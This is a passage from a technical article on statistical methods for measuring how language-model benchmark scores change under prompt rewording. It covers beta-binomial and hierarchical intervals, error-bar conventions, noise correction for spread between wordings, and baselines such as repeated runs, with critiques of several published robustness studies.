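The goal is to estimate θ, the average rate over all statements of the kind. The number *d* controls how alike the statements' rates are. A large *d* keeps all the rates close to θ, while a small one puts many of them near 0 or 1. The intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(*d* + 1), so a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a *d* of 2.33.

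Averaging over the unknown θₜ gives a beta-binomial distribution for the number of successes on each statement. Its variance is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The model therefore accounts for correlation just as the clustered formula does, but it also keeps success rates between 0% and 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues compute the interval by importance sampling. They draw 10,000 pairs of values from the priors of θ and *d* and calculate how probable the observed counts would be under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities and take the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. The code is about a dozen lines of Python and needs only the numbers of successes and responses for each statement, which can differ between statements.

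In their simulations of grouped data, only this method had correct coverage at every sample size. The main result was guaranteed because the data again came from the model's own priors, but coverage remained close to ideal in checks where they changed the distribution of θ or fixed its value.

Those checks varied the accuracy but not the prior on *d*, a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is far from neutral. It implies a median ρ of about 0.59, with only a 10% probability that ρ is below 0.3 and about a one in 8,000 probability that it is below 0.1. The LeetCode results of Zhou and colleagues, with a median ρ of 0.74, fit this prior well. Indeed's measurement of 0.02 for one model does not, and with few statements the prior would make the interval for such a model too wide. With 40 statements and 25 responses to each, the data largely outweigh the prior. For smaller tests, a uniform prior on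 ρ itself would be easier to defend.

### Hierarchical models

The beta-binomial model has one level of grouping, while a hierarchical model can have several, such as responses within statements and statements within topics. The hierarchical model estimates the variation at every level together. It also pulls estimates for groups with little data toward the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling.

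*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It belongs to the same broad family as NIST's mixed models, with priors added. One example is GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks the models succeeded in all attempts or in none. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a plain binomial one, judged by a criterion that estimates how well each would predict new data. Many robustness tests will show the same pattern, since a model often has a firm position on one statement and none on another.

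Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but they support this with general arguments and worked examples, not measurements of coverage. Priors strongly affect the results in such small samples. In one of the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. These rates differ by almost 1.8 in log-odds, whereas under the prior, domains differ by roughly 0.1. Thousands of questions easily outweigh the prior, but with 20 questions per domain, the prior would pull the two estimates much closer together.

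They also object to uniform priors, because an analyst usually knows something about how hard a test is. This objection is fair when the aim is the best possible prediction, but readers of a published robustness score want to know what the test found, and an informative prior mixes that with the tester's expectations. A tester who uses an informative prior should also report the result under at least one other prior.

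Sometimes the groups are not known in advance. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) addresses tests in which many prompts are near-copies of one another, which is common in collections of adversarial prompts. Its method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers. It treats the number of groups as unknown, gives all prompts in a group the same success rate, and weights the groups equally in the final score.

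They tested it on four adversarial robustness benchmarks with two small open models, sampling 25 responses per prompt. Its prediction errors were 4% to 73% lower than those of methods that ignore similarity between prompts. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one benchmark, the two models' simple averages were 31% and 21%. After similar prompts were grouped, the averages were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent gap came from prompts that repeated one another.

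Intervals from this method need careful interpretation. On that benchmark, the first model's interval shrank from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, even though the method identified fewer independent prompts. The interval can shrink because the score is an average over the groups in the test, and the interval doesn't account for the variation from sampling new groups. It therefore applies to these groups of prompts, not to adversarial prompts in general. It also leaves out most of the uncertainty about how to group the prompts. With groups labelled by human annotators, the same model scored 20%, well below the interval.

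In most robustness tests, the tester already knows which wordings belong to which statement, so they don't need to estimate the grouping. Llewellyn and colleagues' method could still help find near-duplicate statements. The tester could then treat each set of near-duplicates as one unit and use the simpler intervals above.

### What to draw on a chart

Charts of AI results often show error bars of one standard error each way, which are 68% intervals and about half as long as 95% intervals. Arawjo argues against them in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026). The post opens with a chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar overlaps no other, but the bars overlap when they are redrawn as 95% intervals.

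According to the post, most AI developers that draw error bars use standard errors, often without labelling them. Anthropic mentions bootstrap sampling within problems in one caption but does not state there whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. The only clearly labelled 95% intervals Arawjo found were from METR, an evaluation organisation.

The post reports that readers treat a one-standard-error bar as if it almost certainly contained the true value, and that they draw fewer false conclusions from 95% intervals. Arithmetic supports the second point. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is 0.6%. A reader who takes non-overlapping bars as proof of a difference will therefore often be wrong with one-standard-error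 bars but rarely with 95% intervals. Readers can still make the opposite mistake, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

Specialists can also confuse standard-error bars with 95% intervals. Luettgau and colleagues plot standard errors next to 95% Bayesian intervals and conclude that the standard errors are misleadingly narrow. Their Bayesian interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding score runs from 44% to 49%. The ordinary 95% interval for a score of 47% on 1,257 questions runs from 44% to 50%, so nearly all of the apparent difference comes from comparing a one-standard-error bar, which is roughly a 68% interval, with a 95% interval.

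Readers can still misinterpret charts that show intervals. The post cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) on bar charts with error bars. Readers tend to see values inside the coloured bar as likelier than values equally far above its top, and they treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. They made more accurate judgements when the colour faded out gradually. Arawjo's software draws such charts, but a plain 95% interval with a label is also a large improvement on an unlabelled bar.

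The standard error still belongs in the text or a table, as Arawjo agrees in his post. Readers need it to combine results from several tests or to compute an interval at another confidence level, and they can't easily recover it from an asymmetric interval. For the running example, a complete entry would be "0.80 (standard error 0.036; 95% interval 0.72 to 0.86; 40 statements, 25 responses each)". For a perfect score, the standard error is zero and therefore uninformative, so the entry should give the count instead, as in "20 of 20 statements, 95% Wilson interval 84% to 100%".

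## How much of the spread between wordings is sampling noise?

Sampling noise makes the measured spread between wordings too large on average, so the spread can look substantial even if wording makes no difference. The range, for example, is the highest wording average minus the lowest. The highest tends to come from a wording that got lucky responses, and the lowest from one that got unlucky ones. Averaging over many repeats of the test does not remove this bias, although it does reduce chance errors in a mean score, which push the score up about as often as down.

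### A ten-point range from nothing

Suppose a tester puts 100 statements into 10 shared wordings and collects one response to each combination. Suppose also that the wordings have no effect and that the variance within statements is 0.112, as in the running example. The noise in each wording's average then has a standard deviation of √(0.112/100) = 0.0335. Differences between statements don't add to this noise, because every wording covers the same 100 statements.

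The expected range of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 3.08 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 0.0335, so the expected range is 3.08 × 0.0335 = 0.103, and the tester would typically report that rewording moves the score by about 10 points. The range would exceed 15 points by chance alone in 5% of such tests.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about choosing the better of two treatments after an experiment, derives the bias for two options. If both are equally good and their averages have noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the larger average exceeds the true value by

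√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2π)

on average. For two of the wordings above, this is 1.9 points. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many statements would halve it. The bias also depends on the true difference. If two wordings really differ by 10 points, chance rarely reverses their order, and the measured gap is less than 0.1 points too large on average.

Other measures of spread have the same problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether features of the instructions given to automated judges, such as length or choice of verb, explained how well the judges agreed. It used eta-squared, the share of variance that lies between groups, and found seemingly sizeable values of 0.26 to 0.48. Random groupings of five paraphrases gave the same values, because sorting five values at random into two groups accounts for a quarter of their variance on average,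 and sorting them into three groups accounts for half.

### Why more wordings give a larger range

Adding a wording can widen the range but never narrow it. In the next table, only the number of wordings changes; there are still 100 statements and a true score of 0.80 under every wording.

| Wordings | Expected range | Expected score of the worst wording | Typical standard deviation between wordings |
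|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.781 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.772 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.761 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.748 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 0.033 |

The last column is the standard deviation, computed as the square root of the average variance. It also comes entirely from noise, but it does not grow with the number of wordings, so it is a better measure for comparing tests.

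Ranges over different numbers of wordings are not comparable, even when the wordings have real effects. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which uses language models to imitate people in psychology experiments, compares the range over three paraphrases of one prompt with the range over four designs of the simulated participant. The range over designs was larger in all four cases tested. But if the underlying spread is the same, a range over four values is on average about 22% larger than a range over three, so the comparison slightly favours that result.

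*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) explains that the score of the worst group in a data set depends on how many groups the tester defines and on which group happens to be lowest in the sample. The worst wording has a similar problem. If a developer retrains a model and its worst-wording score rises by three points, the old and new scores may belong to different wordings.

### Subtracting the noise

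Noise is independent of the true wording effects, so the two variances add up. This gives a simple correction:

true variance between wordings ≈ observed variance of the wording averages − noise variance of one average.

Suppose the real effects of the ten wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 0.0009). Adding the sampling variance of 0.00112 gives an observed variance of about 0.00202, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points and an expected range of 14 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance recovers the true standard deviation of 3 points, which gives an expected range of 9 points.

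The tester can use the same figures to correct the worst wording's score. Only 45% of the 0.00202 is true variance, so on average a wording's true score is 45% as far from the overall mean as its measured score. If the lowest of the ten averages is 0.73 and the overall mean is 0.80, the best estimate of that wording's true score is 0.80 − 0.45 × 0.07 = 0.77. Alternatively, the tester can identify the worst wording using half of the statements and score it on the other half.

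To estimate the noise, the tester needs repeated responses to the same prompt. For a binary score, if *R* responses to one wording of one statement average *p*, the noise variance of that average is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*R* − 1). The statement in the first section, where the model kept its position in 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 of five responses, gives noise variances of 0, 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, or 0.028 on average. Subtracting this from the observed variance between wordings, 0.060, leaves 0.032, so the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.18. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because if all five wordings had a true rate of 0.80, the expected range would be 0.39, and a range at least as large as the observed 0.60 would occur 21% of the time.

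Wang warns that the standard deviation of the averages from a few runs can be quite an inaccurate measure of the noise in a whole test, and that results for individual questions give a much better estimate. Five runs supply only five averages, whereas 100 statements in ten wordings supply 1,000 separate estimates of the noise.

The corrected variance can be negative, which means the wording averages differed by less than noise alone would typically produce. In the ten-wording test without any wording effect, this happens 56% of the time. For a single test, the tester can report a negative variance as a spread of zero. But when averaging corrected variances over many statements or models, the tester should keep the negative values. Setting them to zero raises these underestimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged, which brings the upward bias back.

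A mixed model does this subtraction automatically because it includes response noise as a separate source of variation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests whether models that handle images and text give in to social pressure. It used five kinds of pressure, each worded four ways, and fitted a mixed model to 7,134 judged responses. The standard deviation between paraphrases was 0.45 in log-odds, or about 7 percentage points for a rate near 80% and 11 points for a rate near 50%. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times as large.

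### When there is only one response per prompt

With one response to each combination of statement and wording, the leftovers defined in the section on shared wordings mix response noise with the interaction. Whether the tester needs to separate the two depends on the claim. Suppose the leftover variance of 0.112 consists of 0.02 from the interaction and 0.092 from response noise. If the claim is about how much the templates differ over all statements of the kind, the interaction is also sampling noise, because it depends on which 100 statements the test included, and the tester should subtract the whole 0.112/100. If the claim covers only these 100 statements, the interaction is a real difference, and the tester should subtract only 0.092/100, which takes repeated responses to estimate.

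For paraphrases written for each statement, the problem is much worse. The tester then wants to measure the effect of wording on a single statement, but one response per paraphrase leaves that effect mixed with response noise. Adding statements doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise average of spreads that are each too large. The tester needs more responses to each wording, or a model with the randomness switched off. Running an unchanged prompt several times, as *JudgeSense* does, directly measures how much responses vary without rewording.

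### Intervals for a spread

The usual interval for a variance can be adjusted to give an interval for the corrected spread between shared wordings. With ten wordings and an observed variance of 0.00202, the 95% interval for the total variance runs from 0.00096 to 0.00673. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.00112 from both ends gives −0.00016 to 0.00561. Setting the negative end to zero and taking square roots gives an interval of 0 to 7.5 points for the standard deviation of the true wording effects, with an estimate of 3. This assumes that wording effects are roughly normal and treats the noise variance as known.

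A plain bootstrap over statements increases the bias, because the observed wording averages already contain noise and resampling adds the same amount again. In the example without any wording effect, the measured range averages 10 points, and the range in the resamples averages about 15. The resulting interval also can't include zero, because a range is never negative and is almost never exactly zero. If the claim covers only the tested wordings, the tester can still use the bootstrap by calculating the variance in each resample and subtracting the noise variance twice, once for each round of sampling.

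Romanou and colleagues resampled their six multiple-choice question sets and recalculated the range and the worst drop each time, which produced some awkward intervals. GPT-5's range across three kinds of padding was 1.60 points, with an interval from 0.49 to 12.56. With only six question sets, one unusual set can appear several times in a resample and widen the gaps between padding types. For Llama 3.1 70B, the worst drop under paraphrasing was −0.01 points, but its interval, from 0.00 to 0.98, excludes that estimate. All three kinds of paraphrase raised this model's average accuracy, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. The calculation seems to count gains as drops of zero, so the result can't show that rewording helped.

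Resampling the wordings errs in the other direction. A resample of ten wordings omits the best or the worst one 59% of the time, so its range is often smaller than the observed range and never larger. With very few wordings, the interval reproduces the observed extremes. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures how far assertive phrasing shifts models toward the answer it favours. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points in three families of prompts, and 30.4 on average. Resampling both the 100 questions and the three families gave an interval from 20.7 to 42.0. One resample in 27 (3.7%) draws only the family with the smallest effect. The interval cuts off just 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit had to fall near that family's result.

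*AfriSyCo* therefore presents this interval as a sensitivity analysis, not as an inference about unseen prompts. The distinction matters because paraphrasing a prompt can change the result substantially. In the paper's separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

### Ranges over many prompt formats

The range became a popular measure through FormatSpread, a method that *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced for changes in layout. It uses a set of rules to vary a prompt's separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering without changing its words. The researchers sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. With Llama 2 and Falcon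 models, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread exceeded 70 points on a few tasks.

Sclar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because ten formats are unlikely to include the best and worst ones possible. That is right about the formats, but it ignores noise, which inflates the figures. Each task had 1,000 examples, and the main scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options, which involves no random sampling, so the remaining noise comes from the choice of examples. If two formats of equal quality disagreed on 20% of examples, each format's accuracy would have noise of about 1 point, and ten such formats would have an expected range of 3.1 points. Subtracting that in quadrature from the median spread of 7.5 points leaves about 6.8. Most of the median spread is therefore likely to be real, and noise can't explain a spread of 70 points.

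Their test of GPT-3.5 used 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points, compared with 7.5 points for the other models, which were tested on ten. Testing more formats widens the expected range, from about 3.1 standard deviations for ten normal values to 5.8 for 320. If format effects are roughly normal, the median spreads correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for the other models. GPT-3.5 would then be less than half as sensitive to format as the other models, even though the raw spreads are similar.

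Testing all 320 formats on every example would have taken a lot of compute, so FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats, using half of a fixed budget for each. It tests formats on more examples if their results so far look promising. A format that was lucky at first usually falls back as more results come in. The scores of the final two formats can still partly reflect luck, and the simplest remedy is to run both on fresh examples and compute a confidence interval for the gap from only those results.

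### Standard deviations for each question

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, calculates a standard deviation for each question. Every multiple-choice question has three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model sees each wording with the answer options in eight random orders. The robustness score, XParaCon, is

−log₂(average over questions of the standard deviation of the three accuracies),

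so a higher value means greater consistency. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19 on general knowledge, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, or 0.093.

These standard deviations include the chance variation that remains after averaging eight answers. Suppose a model were right 80% of the time on every question under every wording, with independent errors. The standard deviation of its three accuracies would still average about 0.125, and its XParaCon would be 3.0 instead of infinite. Real models are less random than this, because they get many questions right or wrong under all eight orders. But without an estimate of the chance variation, a reader can't tell how much of a score reflects wording. With only three accuracies per question, the divisor in the standard deviation also matters, and using three instead of two raises every XParaCon by 0.29.

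An interval for the average standard deviation is easy to calculate because each question supplies one standard deviation. Choi reports no intervals for the general-knowledge test, which has 470 questions. If the standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B vary by about 0.15 between questions, the 95% interval for their average runs from 0.206 to 0.233, or from 2.10 to 2.28 in XParaCon. A bootstrap over questions would give nearly the same interval. Both methods show how precise the average is, but their intervals are centred on a value that includes noise.

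RoParQ also selected its questions using Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only those for which the model answered one or two of the three wordings correctly under all eight orders. The data set therefore consists of questions on which this model had been inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them, because some of that inconsistency was specific to the version tested. Choi trained three small models to check their answers against paraphrases. On general knowledge, XParaCon rose by 0.44 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only by 0.19 for Mistral 7B and 0.07 for Qwen3 4B. Selection could account for part of Llama's larger gain. On mathematics the pattern is less clear, since Qwen3 4B gained almost as much as Llama. Selecting new test questions with a different model would show whether selection contributed.

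### Strict, average and any-wording accuracy

Faghih and colleagues compare strict accuracy, which requires success under every wording, with any-wording accuracy, which requires success under at least one. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had a strict accuracy of 58.5%, an average accuracy of 73.7% and an any-wording accuracy of 85.7%. They interpret the gap between strict and any-wording accuracy as knowledge that the model has but can't reliably retrieve.

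The gap also depends on the number of wordings. In the running example, wording has no effect and each wording gets one response. The example shows how much the number of wordings matters if the rates at which the model keeps its position follow a beta distribution.

| Wordings per statement | Success under every wording | Success under at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 61% | 95% |
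| 5 | 52% | 98% |
| 8 | 44% | 99% |

Response noise alone thus produces a gap of 46 points with five wordings. Faghih and colleagues largely avoided this noise by turning off the randomness in responses, so their gaps mainly reflect wording. The number of wordings still matters, and it varied in their study. For GSM8K's mathematics questions, an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question passed the original checks, and 4.37 passed a stricter check by two models.

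A tester can compare questions that have different numbers of wordings by calculating the chance that *k* wordings, drawn at random from those tested, would all succeed. If *s* of *K* wordings succeeded, this is the number of ways to choose *k* from *s* divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from *K*. A question with seven successes in eight wordings fails the strict criterion, but it scores 35/70 = 0.5 for *k* = 4. Averaging these scores over questions gives the strict accuracy for four wordings. Applying the same calculation to failures and subtracting the average from 1 gives the any-wording accuracy.

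For GPT-4.1 on 405 TruthfulQA questions, the Wilson interval runs from 54% to 63% for strict accuracy and from 82% to 89% for any-wording accuracy. Average accuracy and the version for *k* wordings are fractions for each question, so they need the intervals for statement averages. Resampling whole questions also works for all of these measures. Resampling wordings within a question doesn't, because a resample often leaves out the one wording that failed, which raises strict accuracy.

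### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Correcting for noise can't show whether the remaining spread comes from the model's answers or from how the tester grades them. Hua and colleagues tested whether grading was the source, using seven models with randomness switched off, six question sets and 12 templates written by GPT-4o. They graded the same tasks both by conventional automatic methods and with a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it.

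The researchers found the large fall in Gemma 2's standard deviation reported earlier. They also measured how similarly different templates ranked the models, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates.

| Question set | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same human grade under all templates |
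|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the automatic method recognised equivalent expressions and did as well as the judge. So a judge is unnecessary if the automatic scoring accepts every form of a correct answer. A judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when the model judged its own answers, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

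Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their results support this for average accuracy, but the last column shows that many individual answers still changed. For 27% of the questions people checked, and almost half of those from GPQA, the grades they gave differed between templates. These changes mostly cancelled in the average. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of questions changed grade. If the grades on those questions have a typical variance of 0.15, independent changes alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.14 × 0.15/1000), or about 0.5 points, on a test of 1,000 questions. When the judge graded Gemma 2's answers, the standard deviation was also 0.5 points, so there is little sign that any template was better overall.

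Brittlebench, the test by Romanou and colleagues, mostly damages the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around it, so the Brittlebench results contradict this conclusion less than they seem to. Its default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. A model checked 2,400 of the altered questions and found lost information in only five, so the questions generally remained answerable. Typos and similar damage caused the largest score drops for most models, and they would affect results even if every answer were scored correctly.

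Scoring did contribute to the spread between wordings on Brittlebench's programming questions. When word-level changes split words in the prompt, models copied the split words into their code, as in "numbe r", and the program no longer ran even where the intended logic was correct. Qwen 32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

The clearest remaining conflict is GPT-5 in minimal reasoning mode, which lost 4.6 to 5.7 points under all three kinds of paraphrase. The average loss was 5.0 points, so picking the worst of the three exaggerates it only slightly. A lucky run on the original questions, the baseline for all three drops, is unlikely to have inflated them, because padded prompts scored within one point of that baseline. Brittlebench accepts an answer only if the model puts its letter inside a specified tag. Having a judge regrade GPT-5's responses would show whether the paraphrases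 led to wrong answers or to correct answers in the wrong format.

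## What baseline shows whether a robustness score is high or low?

Suppose the tester in the running example collects only one response to each of the five wordings and finds that the model gives the same answer under every wording on 54% of statements. In this example, response noise alone would produce an expected score of 54%, so the score doesn't show that the model is fragile, even though it seems low.

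To judge a score, the tester needs a baseline, which is the score a simpler process would get on the same test. Which baseline to use depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Baseline | Strict consistency over five wordings | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| a coin-flipper | 6% | whether the answers are steadier than pure chance |
| independent responses, each with an 80% chance of success | 33% | whether the model is steadier than its average score alone implies |
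| five runs of the unchanged prompt | 54% | whether rewording changes more than rerunning does |
| always "agree" | 100% | whether the model could get a high score by ignoring the statement |

The 54% again assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution. People answering the same questions provide another baseline, which has to be estimated from data. Another model can also serve as the baseline, as the next section describes.

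### Repeating the unchanged prompt

For a repeat baseline, the tester runs the unchanged prompt again and scores the repeats as if they were rewordings. This is the most useful baseline for a robustness test because it isolates the effect of the wording.

The probability that two binary responses disagree is twice the variance they do not share. In the version of the running example where wordings contribute 0.02 to the variance, two responses to different wordings of a statement disagree 2 × 0.112 = 22.4% of the time, and two responses to the same wording disagree 2 × 0.092 = 18.4% of the time. A tester could truthfully report that 22% of answers change when a statement is reworded, but only four of those percentage points come from the wording.

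The baseline is also an estimate. On 40 statements, a strict consistency of 54% has a standard error of about 8 points, and so does its repeat baseline, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. It helps to subtract the two figures within each statement and compute the standard error from the 40 differences, because a statement that the model answers inconsistently raises both disagreement rates.

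In published comparisons, repeated sampling has sometimes accounted for less variance than prompts and sometimes for more. In the idea-generation test by Haase and colleagues, it accounted for 11% of the variance in originality, compared with 36% for prompts. For the number of ideas, it accounted for 34%, eight times the share for prompts, so a test of that measure with one response per prompt would mostly have measured noise.

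In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had language models fill in workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, mostly on five-point scales, compared with 0.05 points when the Lithuanian version was rerun. Both comparisons used 30 employee profiles, so the fivefold difference is a fair measure of how much the language mattered.

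A baseline from one model may not suit another. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each answered two survey questions ten times in the role of each of 340 respondents. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance between respondents, was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini but 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A change in answers after rewording could therefore be ordinary variation between repeats for GPT-5.4-mini but a clear wording effect for the other two.

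The baseline also depends on which items are repeated. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that models gave exactly the same answer to a repeated questionnaire item in 70.5% of 139 cases. All 139 cases came from three items, each put to up to 50 models. Identical prompts can therefore produce different answers quite often, but three items are too few for a general baseline.

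The number of repeats must also match the number of wordings. In the running example, five runs of one prompt all agree on 54% of statements, but 20 runs all agree on only 30%. A tester who compared five wordings with 20 repeats would conclude that rewording makes the model more consistent.

### The ARENA project

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment tests. They used MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether models attempt harmful persuasion; and their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing. They ran each of 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, 20 times on each base prompt and four times on each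 variation. To make this feasible, they used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy.

They expected larger models to be less affected and deeper changes to have larger effects, but the data showed neither pattern. They then compared the absolute change in each model's score under rewording with the change under repetition. On the sycophancy test, almost all models' scores changed more under rewording. On the other two tests, most models' scores did too, but the difference was less clear.

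If rewording had no effect and the comparison were fair, each model would have an even chance of changing more under rewording. At least 13 of 14 models would then do so in about one in 1,000 tests, so the sycophancy result is hard to explain by chance. At least eight would do so 40% of the time, so a bare majority on the other tests would be weak evidence of an effect.

Whether the comparison was fair depends on how the team used the unequal numbers of runs. An average of four responses is noisier than an average of 20, and noise makes absolute changes larger. The next table shows what the average absolute difference would be if wording had no effect, for a single prompt on which the model behaves the same way 80% of the time.

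| Comparison | Average difference from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 4 responses to a rewording and 20 to the control | 18 points |
| 10 control responses and the other 10 | 14 points |
| 1 control response and the other 19 | 32 points |
| 4 control responses and the other 16 | 18 points |

The team does not explain in its write-up how it calculated the change under repetition, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. Splitting the control runs in half would exaggerate the effect of rewording, while comparing single control runs with the rest would hide much of it. The team could fix this without collecting new data by repeatedly drawing four of the 20 control runs at random and comparing them with the other 16.

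The result is also limited because many scores on the unchanged prompts were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. And each test used only two or three base prompts, so the results describe those prompts more than the models' general behaviour, as the team acknowledges.

Presenting the sycophancy prompts as hypothetical had the clearest effect, consistently raising measured sycophancy. The increase was smaller for more capable models, although that trend came largely from the weak Llama models. The increase may not be a failure of robustness, because a user who asks a hypothetical question may want a different kind of answer.

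### When the randomness is switched off

At temperature zero, a model nearly always repeats its answer, so the baseline rate of disagreement between repeated runs is close to zero. Even one changed answer after rewording then exceeds the baseline. Suppose a model would choose "agree" with a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. At temperature zero, it answers "agree" every time under the first wording and "disagree" every time under the second, even though the rewording lowers the probability of "agree" by only two percentage points.

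A few repeats are still worthwhile to check the test setup. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that they are needed even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences and unannounced model updates can change answers. Identical answers can also be stored copies of an earlier one, as Anand discovered.

For a more informative baseline, the tester can run the model at its normal temperature or compare the probabilities of the answer options. The tester can also use a different harmless change as the baseline. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires, mostly at zero temperature, with the questions in 250 random orders. They also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question and compared the variability from paraphrasing with the variability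 from reordering. Paraphrasing increased variability significantly in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. This does not mean that smaller models are more robust, because their answers might already vary so much with question order that paraphrasing adds little.

### Rewording as the baseline

Some tests measure whether a model reacts to a specific detail, such as a patient's gender. Changing the detail also changes the wording, so the baseline is how often the model changes its answer when the text is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead. The gender-swap result is therefore not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

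They also compared this kind of baseline with plain repetition. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions. The researchers edited the descriptions in four ways, such as removing gender or adding uncertain language, which gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. For the repeat baseline, they collected ten responses to each original description and ten to each edited version.

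The permutation test pools the 20 responses for each description, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and measures how far apart the groups are. Repeating the split 10,000 times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. The test requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores, and it would also work for ordinary rewordings.

In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers significantly more than repetition did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded a baseline of paraphrases meant to change about as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the edit. Part of this drop may be due to the paraphrase comparison's different statistics and more demanding test. Still, an effect larger than response noise may reflect only the model's general sensitivity to wording.

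Edits that change more tokens cause more flips. On one of the three questions, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. A light paraphrase would therefore set too low a baseline for a heavy edit. The number of changed tokens also matters when a robustness test compares two kinds of rewording, such as typos and full paraphrases.

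Yang and colleagues' repeat data also show why a significant difference from the baseline can be small. On one question, the two models' answers shifted by almost the same amount, 0.020 and 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was significant only for the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less than half as much as the smaller model's. Only 7 to 80 of the 100 descriptions, depending on the combination, produced any disagreement among the 20 responses. The rest contributed nothing to the test, so its effective sample size was often much smaller than 100.

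### Random and constant responders

If a responder picks at random between two options, its answers to five wordings of a question all match 6.25% of the time. The first answer can be anything, and the other four match it with probability (1/2)⁴. With three wordings, the figure is 25%. With five wordings and four options, it is 0.4%.

These expected values are exact and easy to calculate, but results would still vary from test to test. With 40 statements, a coin-flipper would be consistent on an average of 2.5, but would be consistent on six or more in about 4% of tests.

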